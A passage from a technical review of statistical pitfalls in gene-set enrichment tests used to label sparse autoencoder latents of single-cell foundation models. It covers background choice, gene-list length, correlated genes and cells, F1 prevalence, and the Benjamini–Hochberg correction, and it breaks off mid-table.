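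A random draw from the 8,000 genes contains no gene with the term with probability 0.634, one with probability 0.293 and two with probability 0.064, so the probability of three or more is 0.0096. Using the larger background understated this probability by a factor of ten.

This is because the experiment could detect 90% of the term's genes but only 40% of all genes. Such a difference is typical of terms for basic processes such as protein synthesis, whose genes are active in almost every cell. Any list from this experiment, even a random one, would on average contain 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as many of the term's genes as the full background predicts. The list's apparent fifteenfold enrichment is therefore the product of a factor of 2.25, due to which genes the experiment could detect, and a factor of 6.7, due to the list itself.

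A background that is too large can also understate a term's significance. If only 20 of the term's 200 genes were detectable, an overlap of three would have a p-value of 0.000015, compared with 0.00099 from the full background. Using the full background therefore favors terms whose genes are mostly expressed in the sample over terms whose genes mostly aren't.

Longer gene lists make the error worse. A random draw of 500 genes from the 8,000 detectable ones contains 11 genes with the term on average, but the expected number under the full background is five. An overlap of 11 has a p-value of 0.012 against the full background, so a typical random list would look enriched.

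### What the wrong background did to published studies

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, measured how common the problem is. They drew 200 articles at random from 2,941 open-access articles published in 2019 with keywords such as "enrichment analysis". Of the 200, 186 contained a total of 235 enrichment analyses. About 95% of the analyses that used ORA had an unsuitable background or didn't describe one, and only 8 of 197 described a suitable one.

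This figure combines errors with omissions. Most of the articles gave no background at all, and some may have used a good one without reporting it. But this is unlikely, because many of the common tools are web pages that accept a pasted list of genes, and some don't let the user supply a background. Wijesooriya and colleagues also scored 1,630 analyses for quality and found that the scores were almost unrelated to journal rank (a correlation of 0.06) or citations.

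To measure how the error affects results, they reanalyzed seven RNA sequencing experiments. In one, on liver cells exposed to high glucose, the annotation file listed 39,297 genes, of which 15,635 were detectable. They ran ORA once with all annotated genes as the background and once with only the detectable genes, then compared the significant gene sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of sets found by both analyses divided by the number found by at least one. The average across the seven experiments was 0.44. Changing the background altered the results more than omitting the correction for multiple testing did.

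Bora and colleagues give an example with treated and untreated leukemia cells, where the treatment was the drug azacitidine. They found 207 significant pathways with the detected genes as background and 601 more with all annotated genes, so about three quarters of the longer list was due to the choice of background. They call these 601 false positives, although nobody knows which pathways the drug really affects. The comparison shows only how far the two analyses disagree, and the reason to trust one over the other comes from the theory above.

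Their simulation is stronger evidence, since it used random gene lists, for which every significant result is a false positive. With all annotated genes as background, some gene sets were significant in all 100 simulations, including sets related to cancer. Those sets probably contain many genes that any growing cell line expresses.

### How serious is the problem?

Bora and colleagues themselves call the severity "contentious". The most dramatic figures warrant caution, partly because they come from a single research group (Mark Ziemann is an author of both studies) and partly because the experiments are few and mostly on cultured cells.

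In *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017) call it "sample source bias" when results describe the sample instead of the condition under study. For example, a comparison of brain tumors with healthy brain tissue may return terms about synapses because both samples are brain.

They ran their own enrichment method on 42 microarray datasets that compare patients with healthy people, once with all the genes on the array as background and once without the genes that the samples didn't appear to express. With KEGG gene sets for specific diseases, the choice of background didn't significantly change the p-value or rank of the expected disease. On its own, this result would suggest that the problem is minor.

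They then tested the nine brain datasets for enrichment of GO biological processes. In one dataset, four of the top ten terms were specific to the nervous system when the background was the full array, but only one was after they removed the unexpressed genes. When they instead removed the same number of genes at random, four of the top ten were again specific to the nervous system, so a smaller background alone didn't solve the problem. Across all nine datasets, removing unexpressed genes lowered the total significance of nervous system terms (p = 0.02), while removing random genes had no significant effect (p = 0.10).

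These results fit the arithmetic of the example, where the background matters most when the experiment detects a small share of all genes and the gene sets differ in how many of their genes the sample expresses. The background should matter less for KEGG's disease sets, which are small (about five genes on average) and aren't tied to a tissue, and for microarrays, which detect more of the genome than sequencing does. Wijesooriya and colleagues expect the greatest harm in single-cell data, where only a few thousand genes are detectable. Most of the gene-list studies of latents use such data.

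A large background is sometimes appropriate. In a study of inherited variants, nearly every gene can carry one, so the whole genome is a fair comparison. The whole genome is also a reasonable choice for asking what distinguishes a set of genes from the genome as a whole. A list from a brain sample is richer in synapse genes than the genome is, but it would be a mistake to read that result as a finding about the tumor.

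### Tools that drop unannotated genes

Software can change a correctly chosen background. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) reports that 9 of 15 popular tools, including DAVID, g:Profiler and clusterProfiler, discard every background gene without an annotation in the chosen library. This makes the background too small, which usually understates enrichment.

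Adding one more gene set that contains the entire background forces clusterProfiler to keep every gene. On seven RNA sequencing datasets, this fix raised the number of significant gene sets by 31% to 94%, except in one dataset, where the number of significant GO terms rose from 8 to 54. The problem affected small libraries most. KEGG annotates only 2,727 genes, and its results before and after the fix had a Jaccard similarity of 0.48. For the Human Phenotype Ontology, which links genes to symptoms of disease, the similarity was 0.20.

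The program can drop genes from the list as well. *paraORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own software with clusterProfiler and forced the use of the full background of 20,639 genes. clusterProfiler still counted only the list genes annotated in the library, a set of 50 broad processes, so lists of 13 and 69 genes shrank to 6 and 29. Shortening the list has the opposite effect to shrinking the background. It lowers the expected overlap, so the same observed overlap looks more significant.

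The worked example shows how much these defaults can change a p-value. Suppose a small library annotates 3,000 of the 8,000 detectable genes and 15 of the 20 genes in the list. The overlap is three genes in every row below.

| Background | Background genes | Genes with the term | List genes counted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All protein-coding genes | 20,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.00099 |
| Detectable genes | 8,000 | 180 | 20 | 0.0096 |
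| Detectable genes, but only annotated list genes count | 8,000 | 180 | 15 | 0.0042 |
| Detectable genes with an annotation | 3,000 | 180 | 15 | 0.057 |

The last row tests whether the annotated genes in the list favor this term over others in the library. This is a legitimate question, but it differs from the one in the second row, and a user who pastes a list into a website may not know which one the tool tests.

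Ziemann and colleagues also tested accuracy on simulated data, where they knew which gene sets had changed. Fixing the background problem raised recall by only 2.9% and lowered precision by 1.3%. A fault in how some tools count tests when correcting for multiple testing had a larger effect. Dropped genes therefore seem a smaller problem than a background of undetectable genes, except with small libraries.

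### What a 20-gene list does to the test

Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer and scGPT limits every latent's list to 20 genes. Bora and colleagues suggest that the best list length for a differential expression study is 700 to 900 genes, or 5% to 9% of those detected, which is about forty times as long.

The hypergeometric formula holds for a gene list of any length, but a short list limits what the test can find. The table shows how large an overlap must be to give a p-value below 0.01 when the list has 20 genes and the background has 8,000.

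| Genes with the term | Expected overlap | Overlap needed | Enrichment at that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 40-fold |
| 180 | 0.45 | 3 | 6.7-fold |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.8-fold |

With a list of 800 genes, the term with 180 genes would need an overlap of about 29, or 1.6 times the expected 18. A list of 20 therefore misses moderate enrichment and finds only terms that dominate the list or small terms that happen to match a couple of genes. Ziemann and colleagues advise caution with results based on three or fewer shared genes, and a 20-gene list gives results close to that limit for most terms of ordinary size.

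The optimum of 700 to 900 genes doesn't transfer directly to latents, though. Bora and colleagues looked for the length that gave the most significant pathways in their experiment. A drug can change thousands of genes, whereas the sparsity of an autoencoder is supposed to give latents a narrow meaning. If a latent responds to 15 genes for chromosome separation, most of a list of 800 would be unrelated to it. The main weakness of a fixed length is that it ignores how many genes each latent is active at. With a list of 20, a latent active at five genes gets 15 more that have little to do with it, and a latent active at 2,000 genes is judged by only its top 1%.

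One solution is to let the latent set the length. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, about a single-cell model of that name, computes a participation ratio for each latent:

$$\mathrm{PR}_i=\frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $i$ at gene $j$. If the latent is equally active at $m$ genes and inactive at the rest, the ratio is $m$. If one gene has an activation of 10 and a hundred others have an activation of 1, the ratio is about 4, because the strong gene dominates. Across the 5,120 latents, the ratio ranged from one gene to thousands, with a median of about 25. A list of 20 genes is therefore near the median for this model, but it would be far too long for some latents and far too short for others.

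This rule has a weakness for very short gene lists. When the list has one gene, the p-value for each of that gene's terms equals the fraction of background genes annotated with the term. Any such term that covers less than 1% of the background therefore has a p-value below 0.01, even though the test shows only that the gene has that annotation.

### Backgrounds in studies of latents

| Study | How it cuts the list | Background |
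|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | Top 20 genes by mean activation | None named |
| Schuster, automatic pipeline | Thresholds for p-value and fold change | The 13,431 genes in the data |
| Schuster, manual analysis | Adjusted p-value below $10^{-10}$ | Default of the GO website |
| Claye and colleagues | No cut (GSEA on a ranking) | The ranked genes |

Schuster's automatic pipeline comes closest to what the gene-list literature recommends. Its background contains only genes covered by the bone marrow dataset, and its formula divides by all 13,431 of them, including unannotated ones.

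The length of the gene list is a bigger concern. The pipeline loosens its threshold only if no gene passes, so a latent with one qualifying gene keeps a list of one, while a latent with none may get hundreds. The methods describe no minimum length. With a background of 13,431 genes and a cutoff of 0.01, a one-gene list would receive every term of 20 to 134 genes that includes that gene. Some labels could therefore reflect only the database annotations of a single gene.

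The manual analysis in the same paper used a different background. Schuster pasted the lists into the enrichment page of the GO website and kept the default settings. The page runs a tool called PANTHER, which compares a list with all the genes of the organism unless the user supplies another background. For three of the latents, the gene lists came from comparisons within a single type of B cell, a kind of immune cell. This is similar to the brain tumor case. Immune genes make up a larger share of the genes that B cells express than of the whole genome, so the default background favors immune terms even for a random list of those expressed genes. Two of the three latents received immune labels, response to interferon beta and activation of innate immunity. These labels could still be right, but the test overstates the evidence for them.

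The label for the third latent, 1238, refers to a chemical change to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. Schuster linked this change to cell aging and checked the link with a separate measurement of how accessible the DNA was. Cells with high activation had more tightly closed DNA, as aging cells do. This evidence doesn't depend on the background, but it comes from only 35 high-activation cells.

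Kendiukhov names no background in the paper or its supplement. There are at least three candidates: every gene in the model's vocabulary, every gene that occurs in the sampled cells, and every gene with an annotation in the database. These differ greatly in size for scGPT, whose vocabulary has about 60,700 gene entries but whose input holds at most 1,200 per cell. With the whole vocabulary as background, the overlap of three genes in the worked example would have a p-value of about 0.00004. An overlap of two would have a p-value of 0.002 with that background, compared with 0.07 with a background of 8,000 genes.

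The cells sampled for Geneformer were all K562 cells, which divide quickly. A vocabulary background would favor terms for what such cells do all the time, such as cell division, protein synthesis and metabolism. Labels of this kind are common in the atlas, though they may still be correct. The cell cycle latent with CDK1 and CDC20 among its top genes would probably keep its label under any reasonable background. Even with a background of 8,000 genes, an overlap of four with a 180-gene term has a p-value of 0.0009. Labels that rest on two or three genes with everyday functions are the ones at risk.

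Kendiukhov's comparison between layers is safer than the comparison between models. The 18 layers of Geneformer used the same cells and presumably the same background, so a mistake in the background would affect them all similarly, and the changes from layer to layer may well hold. Geneformer and scGPT, however, differ in both vocabulary and cells. Using the whole vocabulary as the background would have raised scGPT's share of labeled latents more, because its vocabulary is larger. But scGPT had the lower share (31%, against 52% for Geneformer), so this mistake couldn't explain the gap.

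The analysis code is public, so someone could rerun the tests with a stated background. A simple check would be to draw random lists of 20 genes from those found in the sampled cells and run the same test on them. If many of the lists received labels, the background would be responsible.

GSEA, which Claye and colleagues used, needs no separate background, because it compares the members of a gene set with all the other genes in the ranking. Bora and colleagues recommend methods of this type partly for that reason. But the researcher still decides which genes to rank. In an attribution method, a gene that neither cell expresses gets a score of zero, since swapping its value changes nothing. If a ranking included thousands of such genes, the expressed genes would move toward its ends, and a set made up mostly of expressed genes could look enriched for that reason alone. As with ORA, the remedy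 is to rank only genes that could have had a nonzero score.

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* trained the autoencoder on PBMC3K, a dataset of human blood cells, and found significant GO labels for about 64% of latents, compared with 34% for AIDO.Cell's raw activations. Most of these blood cells are immune cells, so with a background of all human genes, both latents and raw activations would easily get immune labels. The difference between the two rates would be more informative than either rate alone, provided that both used the same background and lists of similar length.

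### Prevalence, the detector's version of the background

A study that scores latents as detectors has a set of residues or nucleotides on which it computes the score, instead of a background gene list. The F1 score depends on the prevalence, which is the share of these positions that carry the annotation.

Write $q$ for the prevalence, $r$ for the recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, which is the share of unannotated positions where the latent is active. Then the F1 score is

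$$F_1=\frac{2qr}{qr+(1-q)f+q}$$

The terms $qr$ and $(1-q)f$ are the true and false positives as shares of all positions. A latent that is always active has $r=f=1$ and scores $2q/(1+q)$, which is above 0.5 when the prevalence $q$ is above one third. A latent that is active at a random share $a$ of positions scores $2qa/(q+a)$ on average in a large sample. This score rises with $a$, so the best score a latent can get without any information is that of the always-active latent.

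The table compares this with a fairly good detector, which is active at 80% of annotated positions and 1% of the others.

| Prevalence | F1, always active | F1, good detector |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.14 |

The good detector behaves identically in every row, but it passes a threshold of 0.5 in the first three and fails badly in the last. A researcher could make it pass by removing proteins that lack the annotation, which raises the prevalence. The choice of gene background also changes results, but in the opposite direction. Adding genes that could never have entered the gene list usually makes the list look better, while adding proteins without the annotation makes a detector look worse because it can produce more false positives.

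Simon and Zou's evaluation avoids one form of this problem because it used the same sample of proteins for every concept. Scores are therefore comparable between latents on the same concept, but not between concepts, because prevalence differs. Their rule allowed concepts with as few as 1,500 annotated residues in 25,000 proteins. If those proteins averaged 300 residues, the prevalence would be 0.02%, and to score 0.5, a latent with a recall of 0.8 could be active at no more than about 3 in 10,000 unannotated residues. A count of matches gives such a match the same weight as one on a common annotation.

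DNA models are the opposite case. Adenine makes up about 30% of the human genome, so a latent that is always active has an F1 of about 0.46 as an adenine detector. An F1 of 0.5 for a single nucleotide is therefore almost no evidence that a latent detects it. Reporting the prevalence beside each F1 score would let readers compute the always-active baseline and see how far a latent exceeds it. Recall and the false positive rate are also worth reporting separately, because neither changes when the evaluation set gains or loses positives or negatives similar to those it already has.

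## Correlated genes and repeated cells

Even with a correct background, the hypergeometric formula treats each gene as a separate draw, although genes for one process tend to enter a list together. Cells from one donor are also related, because they share that donor's genome, age and illnesses. Treating related genes or cells as independent overstates the number of independent observations, which usually makes the p-value too small.

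### What an enrichment p-value refers to

Every enrichment test combines a null hypothesis with an assumption about what counts as repeating the experiment. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) distinguish two versions of each in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*.

A competitive null holds if the genes in a set differ between two groups of samples no more often than the genes outside it. A self-contained null holds if none of the genes in the set differ. If 30% of all genes differ between a tumor and healthy tissue, and 30% of the genes in some set do too, the competitive null is true for that set but the self-contained null is false. The self-contained null would also be false for almost every other set in that comparison. ORA tests the competitive null.

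A p-value describes how often repeats of an experiment would give a result at least this strong by chance, so its meaning depends on what counts as a repeat. A biologist who repeats an experiment measures the same genes in new people or animals, which Goeman and Bühlmann call subject sampling. The formula for ORA assumes gene sampling, in which a repeat draws new genes and measures them in the same subjects. A small p-value from ORA is therefore evidence that other genes with the same term would behave similarly in these subjects, but it isn't evidence that the result would hold in new subjects.

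Goeman and Bühlmann use iGA, a 2004 method, to show how far the two ideas can diverge. Its developers claimed it could produce "statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication", even from a single pair of samples. The claim is correct under gene sampling, which counts thousands of genes as thousands of observations. But the same logic would let a researcher test one gene in one pair of samples by calling it a gene set with one member, which statisticians would not accept.

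### How correlation inflates the evidence

In the worked example, an overlap of three in a list of 20 genes had a p-value of 0.00099. If genes always entered lists in groups of three with the same annotations, a list of 21 genes would consist of seven draws from about 6,667 groups, 67 of which carry the term. The probability of drawing at least one of those 67 groups, and so getting an overlap of at least three, would be about 0.07. The formula would still give a p-value of about 0.001.

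Real genes are less tightly linked, so Goeman and Bühlmann simulated a range of correlations. They generated expression values for 10,000 genes in two groups of 10 subjects. They divided the genes into 100 sets of 100, with the same correlation between every pair of genes in a set. They put every gene with a *t*-test p-value below 0.05 on the list and ran ORA on each set, for 500,000 sets per correlation. The two groups had no true differences, so every significant set was a false positive.

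| Correlation within a set | Sets with p < 0.05 | Sets with p < 0.001 | Sets with p < 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.0012% |
| 0.4 | 8.8% | 2.3% | 0.50% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 7.5% | 3.7% |

The error is worst for the smallest p-values, the ones that remain significant after a correction for many tests. At a correlation of 0.4, one set in 200 had a p-value below one in a million.

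At a correlation of 0.2 the damage was modest, partly because the *t*-tests ignored the direction of change. For normally distributed scores, the correlation between two squared scores is the square of the original correlation, so 0.2 becomes 0.04. Tests that average signed scores don't have this protection. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, describe a correction for such tests. If each of $m$ genes has a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two scores is $r$, the sum of the scores has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the mean score:

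$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation factor (VIF), which equals 1 if the genes are independent. For 50 genes with an average correlation of only 0.05, it is $1+49\times0.05=3.45$, so the 50 genes carry as much information as 14.5 independent ones. The true standard error is $\sqrt{3.45}=1.86$ times the one that assumes independence. A mean score that appears to lie 3.09 standard errors above zero (one-sided p = 0.001) therefore actually lies 1.66 above it (p = 0.048).

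The VIF grows with the size of the set, so a weak correlation can undo the apparent precision of a large set. For example, *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* estimates an average correlation of 0.185 among 1,538 RNA transcripts in one dataset, which gives a VIF of 285 and leaves the equivalent of 5.4 independent transcripts. The paper warns that this estimate comes from a small sample and may be too high. In another dataset, with 611 transcripts and a correlation of 0.020, the equivalent was 45.7 independent transcripts.

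### The case for competitive tests

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained nulls with subject sampling, and warn that p-values from gene sampling can lead to "wildly misleading interpretations". Many researchers still use competitive tests and have reasonable arguments for doing so.

One is that the competitive question is often the interesting one. In a comparison of cancer with normal tissue, almost every gene set contains a gene whose expression differs, as Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge, so a biologist learns little from a self-contained test. Maleki and colleagues add that a strong change in one gene can make every set that contains it significant, and some genes belong to many sets.

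Small sample sizes are also a problem for subject sampling, which is usually done by shuffling the group labels of the samples. With three samples per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no one-sided p-value can be below 0.05. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that this approach performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group. Larger groups are often impossible in studies of rare diseases.

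Correlation can also be corrected without giving up the competitive null, which is the purpose of Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes its test statistic as

$$T=\frac{\delta}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{\mathrm{VIF}}{m}+\dfrac{1}{p-m}}}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in mean score between the set and the other genes, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $p$ is the total number of genes. The VIF widens the standard error for the set, while the comparison with the other genes remains.

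There is evidence that the correction works, though it can miss true gene sets. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which an enrichment test that assumed genes are independent had found both a true gene set and a false one. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven datasets but missed the true set in two of them.

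According to RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, estimating the correlation separately for each set in CAMERA gives rigorous error control, but sets of strongly co-regulated genes, which biologists find easy to interpret, may not reach the top of the results. A preset correlation of 0.01 is a compromise that ranks these sets higher. Wu and Smyth later made a preset value the default instead of the estimate. For a set of 50 genes, a preset of 0.01 gives a VIF of 1.49. If the true correlation is 0.05, the VIF should be 3.45, so the preset corrects far too little. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* reports tests with presets of 0.01 and 0.05 and with estimated correlations. For its largest sets, of 500 genes, the two presets give VIFs of about 6 and 26.

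The compromise makes sense if the aim is to rank sets for a biologist to read, but it is harder to justify if the aim is to count the significant sets, since that count depends on error control.

### Two ways to permute in GSEA

GSEA can use either kind of sampling to judge its enrichment score, and the choice can matter more than the score itself.

To permute samples, the program shuffles the group labels, recomputes every gene's score, ranks the genes again and calculates a new enrichment score. Each sample keeps all its measurements, so genes that rise and fall together still do so after the shuffle. If a set's genes tend to cluster in the ranking only because they are correlated, they will also cluster in many of the shuffled rankings, and the observed enrichment score will not be unusual.

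To permute genes, the program keeps the original ranking and draws random gene sets of the same size. Randomly chosen genes are mostly unrelated, so they rarely cluster in the ranking. The real set then looks exceptional by comparison, whether its genes respond to the condition or are only correlated with each other.

Maleki and colleagues describe a dispute that shows the size of the effect. Irizarry and colleagues had proposed a simpler method than GSEA. It ignored correlation and compared a set's average score with a normal distribution. In response, Tamayo and colleagues ran both methods on a pancreas dataset, and the simpler one called 42% of the gene sets significant, nearly five times as many as GSEA. Tamayo's group then shuffled the sample labels 1,000 times, which removes any real association. GSEA found almost no significant sets after shuffling, but the simpler method still found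 many.

Goeman and Bühlmann point out that permuting samples tests whether any gene at all is associated with the groups, while GSEA's score compares one set with the rest. This mismatch makes a significant result hard to interpret, and they suspect it contributes to GSEA's low power.

### Correlated genes in a latent's list

A study of latents usually has no treatment and control groups, so there are no labels to shuffle. Goeman and Bühlmann noted the same difficulty with gene clusters found by cluster analysis, where a hypergeometric test has the same faults as in a comparison of two groups. A latent's gene list resembles such a cluster. The model was trained on gene expression across many cells and tends to give co-expressed genes similar representations, so a latent that is active at one gene is likely to be active at genes co-expressed with it.

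The competitive null is still more useful for a latent than the self-contained null, under which the latent responds to none of the genes in a set. The self-contained null is false whenever the latent is active at even one gene in the set. So the sampling needs to change. Kendiukhov's Fisher test treats a latent's top 20 genes as independent draws. If six of them encode subunits of the ribosome, their expression rises and falls together, so they are closer to one or two independent events than six.

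The label "ribosome" could be accurate in that case. Genes that work together are often co-expressed, so a test that detects co-expression also finds real biology. But passing the test wouldn't show that the model has learned something about function, because a researcher could group the same genes directly from the expression data, without a neural network, and those groups would probably pass too. Running the Fisher test on lists of 20 co-expressed genes from the raw data would show how much the latents add. Using a single cell line, as Kendiukhov did for Geneformer, doesn't avoid the problem, since Wu and Smyth found correlations too large to ignore even in uniform populations of cells from genetically identical animals.

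Claye and colleagues run GSEA on their attribution rankings using the "prerank" mode of the software package GSEApy. This mode can only permute genes, because a finished ranking contains no samples. Attribution should rank genes lower if they are merely co-expressed with the important ones, but gene scores may still be correlated, because a model can rely partly on each of several genes that carry the same information.

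The gene sets here are small on average, which limits the variance inflation from correlated genes. Claye and colleagues report that a biological process in the Gene Ontology covers an average of 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes per cell, and 9.1 of the 8,000 genes in scVI. A set of four genes with an average correlation of 0.2 has a VIF of 1.6. Sets of 50 or 100 genes would have much larger factors at the same correlation, and we can infer little from the average about the sets that GSEA selects.

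A correction for correlated genes already exists for principal components. A principal component is a direction in expression data along which samples vary strongly, and, like a latent, it comes without a name. *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* tests whether the genes in a set are more strongly associated with a component than other genes are. It estimates the average correlation within the set from the expression data and adjusts the standard error accordingly. The same adjustment could work for latents, since any study that computes activations already has the cells needed to estimate the correlation. Neither Kendiukhov nor Claye and colleagues describe such an adjustment.

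### Cells from one donor, residues from one family

The variance formula applies to cells as well as genes. Suppose that 1,000 kidney cells come from four donors, 250 each, and that two cells from the same donor have a correlation of 0.05 in some latent's activation. The factor is $1+249\times0.05=13.45$, so the 1,000 cells carry about as much information as 74 independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. Adding more cells from the same four donors hardly helps, because the number of donors limits the effective sample size.

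Claye and colleagues used one dataset of 592,317 cells from 28 patients and another of 329,762 cells from 12. Their procedure allows the 10 most active cells behind a label to all come from one patient. Their method could reveal this, since it computes the share of a latent's active cells that comes from each tissue, cell type or patient. A latent that reappears in the autoencoder they trained on the other dataset also has some support from new patients, which a p-value from permuted genes can't provide.

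Kendiukhov's K562 cells all descend from one person's leukemia. For one part of the study, he compared 20 cells in which researchers had suppressed a particular gene with 100,000 control positions, and looked for latents whose activation differed. Each cell supplies about 2,000 positions, so there are far fewer independent observations than positions. He also required a minimum effect size, which excludes tiny differences that are statistically significant only because there are so many positions, but doesn't exclude a large difference that comes from a few unusual cells.

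For protein models, the repeated unit is the family. Related proteins often have nearly the same sequence, so a latent that detects one will usually detect the others. Six domains of 300 residues each were enough to admit a concept to Simon and Zou's evaluation. If all six belong to close relatives, a high F1 score shows only that the latent detects one kind of sequence. Simon and Zou count recall by domain, which reduces the problem for neighboring residues but not for related proteins. The usual remedy is to group proteins by similarity and keep each group in one half of the data.

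### Why 99% of latents matched a cell type

Kendiukhov also asked whether latents track cell types. He used 1,000 immune, 1,000 kidney and 1,000 lung cells, covering 56 types, from Tabula Sapiens, a collection of human tissues. For every latent he computed the mean activation in each cell type, then applied Fisher's exact test with the BH correction. In layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 latents (99.0%) were enriched for at least one cell type, and he reports similar coverage in the other layers. By comparison, 32.4% of layer 7 latents received a gene-set label.

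Few latents that respond to particular genes could have failed this test, so a result this close to 100% is unsurprising. The null hypothesis is that a latent's activity is unrelated to cell type, so to fail, a latent has to be about equally active in all 56 types. But scGPT takes at most 1,200 genes per cell, starting with the most highly expressed, so the model receives different genes from different cell types. A latent that is active at a gene expressed mostly in kidney cells will be active mostly in kidney cells, whatever the model has learned.

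The test may also detect very small differences. Fisher's test needs counts, but the paper describes only mean activations and doesn't specify whether the counts were of cells or gene positions. If they were of positions, there were about 3.56 million, or an average of 64,000 per cell type. Because 32 of 2,048 latents are active at each position, a typical latent would be active at 1.6% of positions, or about 1,000 in an average-sized cell type. If positions were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about 31, so a latent active only 10% more often in one cell type than elsewhere would be more than three standard deviations above expectation. If the counts were of cells, there would be about 54 per type, and only larger differences would be significant.

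The paper doesn't give the number of donors either. The 1,000 immune cells cover 43 types, an average of 23 cells each, so all the cells of a rare type could easily come from one or two people. A latent that responds to something specific to one donor, such as an infection or the way a laboratory handled the tissue, would then look like a latent for that cell type.

Kendiukhov notes that the enrichments fit the tissues. For example, immune latents are most active in T cells, B cells and macrophages, and kidney latents in podocytes and proximal tubule cells. This makes a coding error unlikely, but latents would show the same pattern if they only detected which genes are in the input. A more demanding test would compare a latent's responses to the same gene in different cell types that express it, such as T cells and podocytes. Another would choose each latent's cell type in one group of donors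 and check it in others. Either test could produce a figure well below 99%, so a high figure would be informative.

### How 141 hypotheses fared against stricter nulls

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) applies much stricter nulls to a related question. The study examines gene embeddings rather than latents. These embeddings are the vectors a model computes for each gene, averaged over cells. The study tests whether their arrangement reflects biology, for instance whether a transcription factor lies near the genes it regulates. A language model proposed and ran the tests in a 52-round loop covering 141 hypotheses. Most of the tests used scGPT embeddings from three human cell datasets, one immune and two lung.

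The study compares its results with four kinds of null, each of which preserves something different about the data:

| Null | What it randomizes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | Each coordinate of the embeddings, across genes | The values of each coordinate |
| Label permutation | Which gene pairs count as regulatory | The number of regulatory pairs |
| Rewiring | The links between neighboring genes | The number of links per gene |
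| Co-expression-matched | Which pairs count as regulatory, among pairs with similar co-expression and numbers of links | Co-expression and numbers of links |

A final audit requires a signal to exceed the 95th percentile of every null at once.

Several results depended heavily on the null. The embeddings contained more loops than shuffled ones in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for lung cells and in all 12 for the other two datasets, but none of 24 tests against rewired networks were significant. As hypothesized, a distance based on random walks between neighboring genes identified regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance. It raised the AUROC, the probability that a true pair scores higher than a false one, by 0.017. The gain fell to 0.008 against the co-expression-matched null and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets. Co-expression therefore accounted for about half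 of this gain.

The most robust finding came from combining groups of neighboring genes with TRRUST records of whether a transcription factor activates or represses its targets. This method improved the AUROC by 0.094 and outperformed its nulls in all the groups tested. Because it needs those records as input, it doesn't show that the embeddings alone contain the information. Adding annotations from STRING and GO increased the gain to as much as 0.134, but none of the nine groups then passed the strict controls. Kendiukhov attributes this to correlation between the added annotations and what the nulls preserve, which let the nulls reproduce more of the signal.

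Of the 141 hypotheses, about 40 had results in the expected direction, roughly 27 of these beat their main null, and fewer than 15 survived the final audit. The surviving signal was concentrated in immune cells. The audit is deliberately severe. A hypothesis that fails it may still be true, because failure means only that some null can produce a signal of the same size.

Even the successes involve fewer independent observations than they seem to. One combination of measures was positive in 72 of 72 runs, but the runs combine three random seeds, three datasets, two ways of splitting the genes and four layers. Changing the seed changes the genes but not the people, so the 72 runs rest on three collections of cells.

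The atlas of latents applies none of these nulls to its gene-set labels, although the co-expression-matched one would be easy to adapt. For each latent, one could draw many random lists of 20 genes whose average co-expression matches that of the latent's own list, and run the same Fisher test on them. The label would be evidence of more than co-expression only if the latent's list overlapped the gene set more than, say, 95% of the matched lists did.

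## The number of tests and what an annotation rate means

A label that beats 95% of matched random lists is reasonable evidence if nobody tested anything else. But Kendiukhov's dictionary for a single layer of Geneformer has 4,608 latents, and if none of them had anything to do with biology, about 230 would still pass such a test by chance. Each latent is also tested against thousands of terms. A count of labeled latents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the researchers ran and how they corrected for them.

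### How the Benjamini–Hochberg correction works

Suppose a researcher tests one gene list against 1,000 terms that have no connection to it. About 5% of the p-values will fall below 0.05, so around 50 terms will look enriched. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also discards many real ones. The BH correction instead limits the FDR, the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It has four steps:

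1. Run all $m$ tests and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank $k$ the threshold $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen FDR.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value doesn't exceed its threshold.
4. Declare the tests at that rank and all smaller ranks significant.

Here are ten p-values with $\alpha=0.05$.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold | Significant |
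|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
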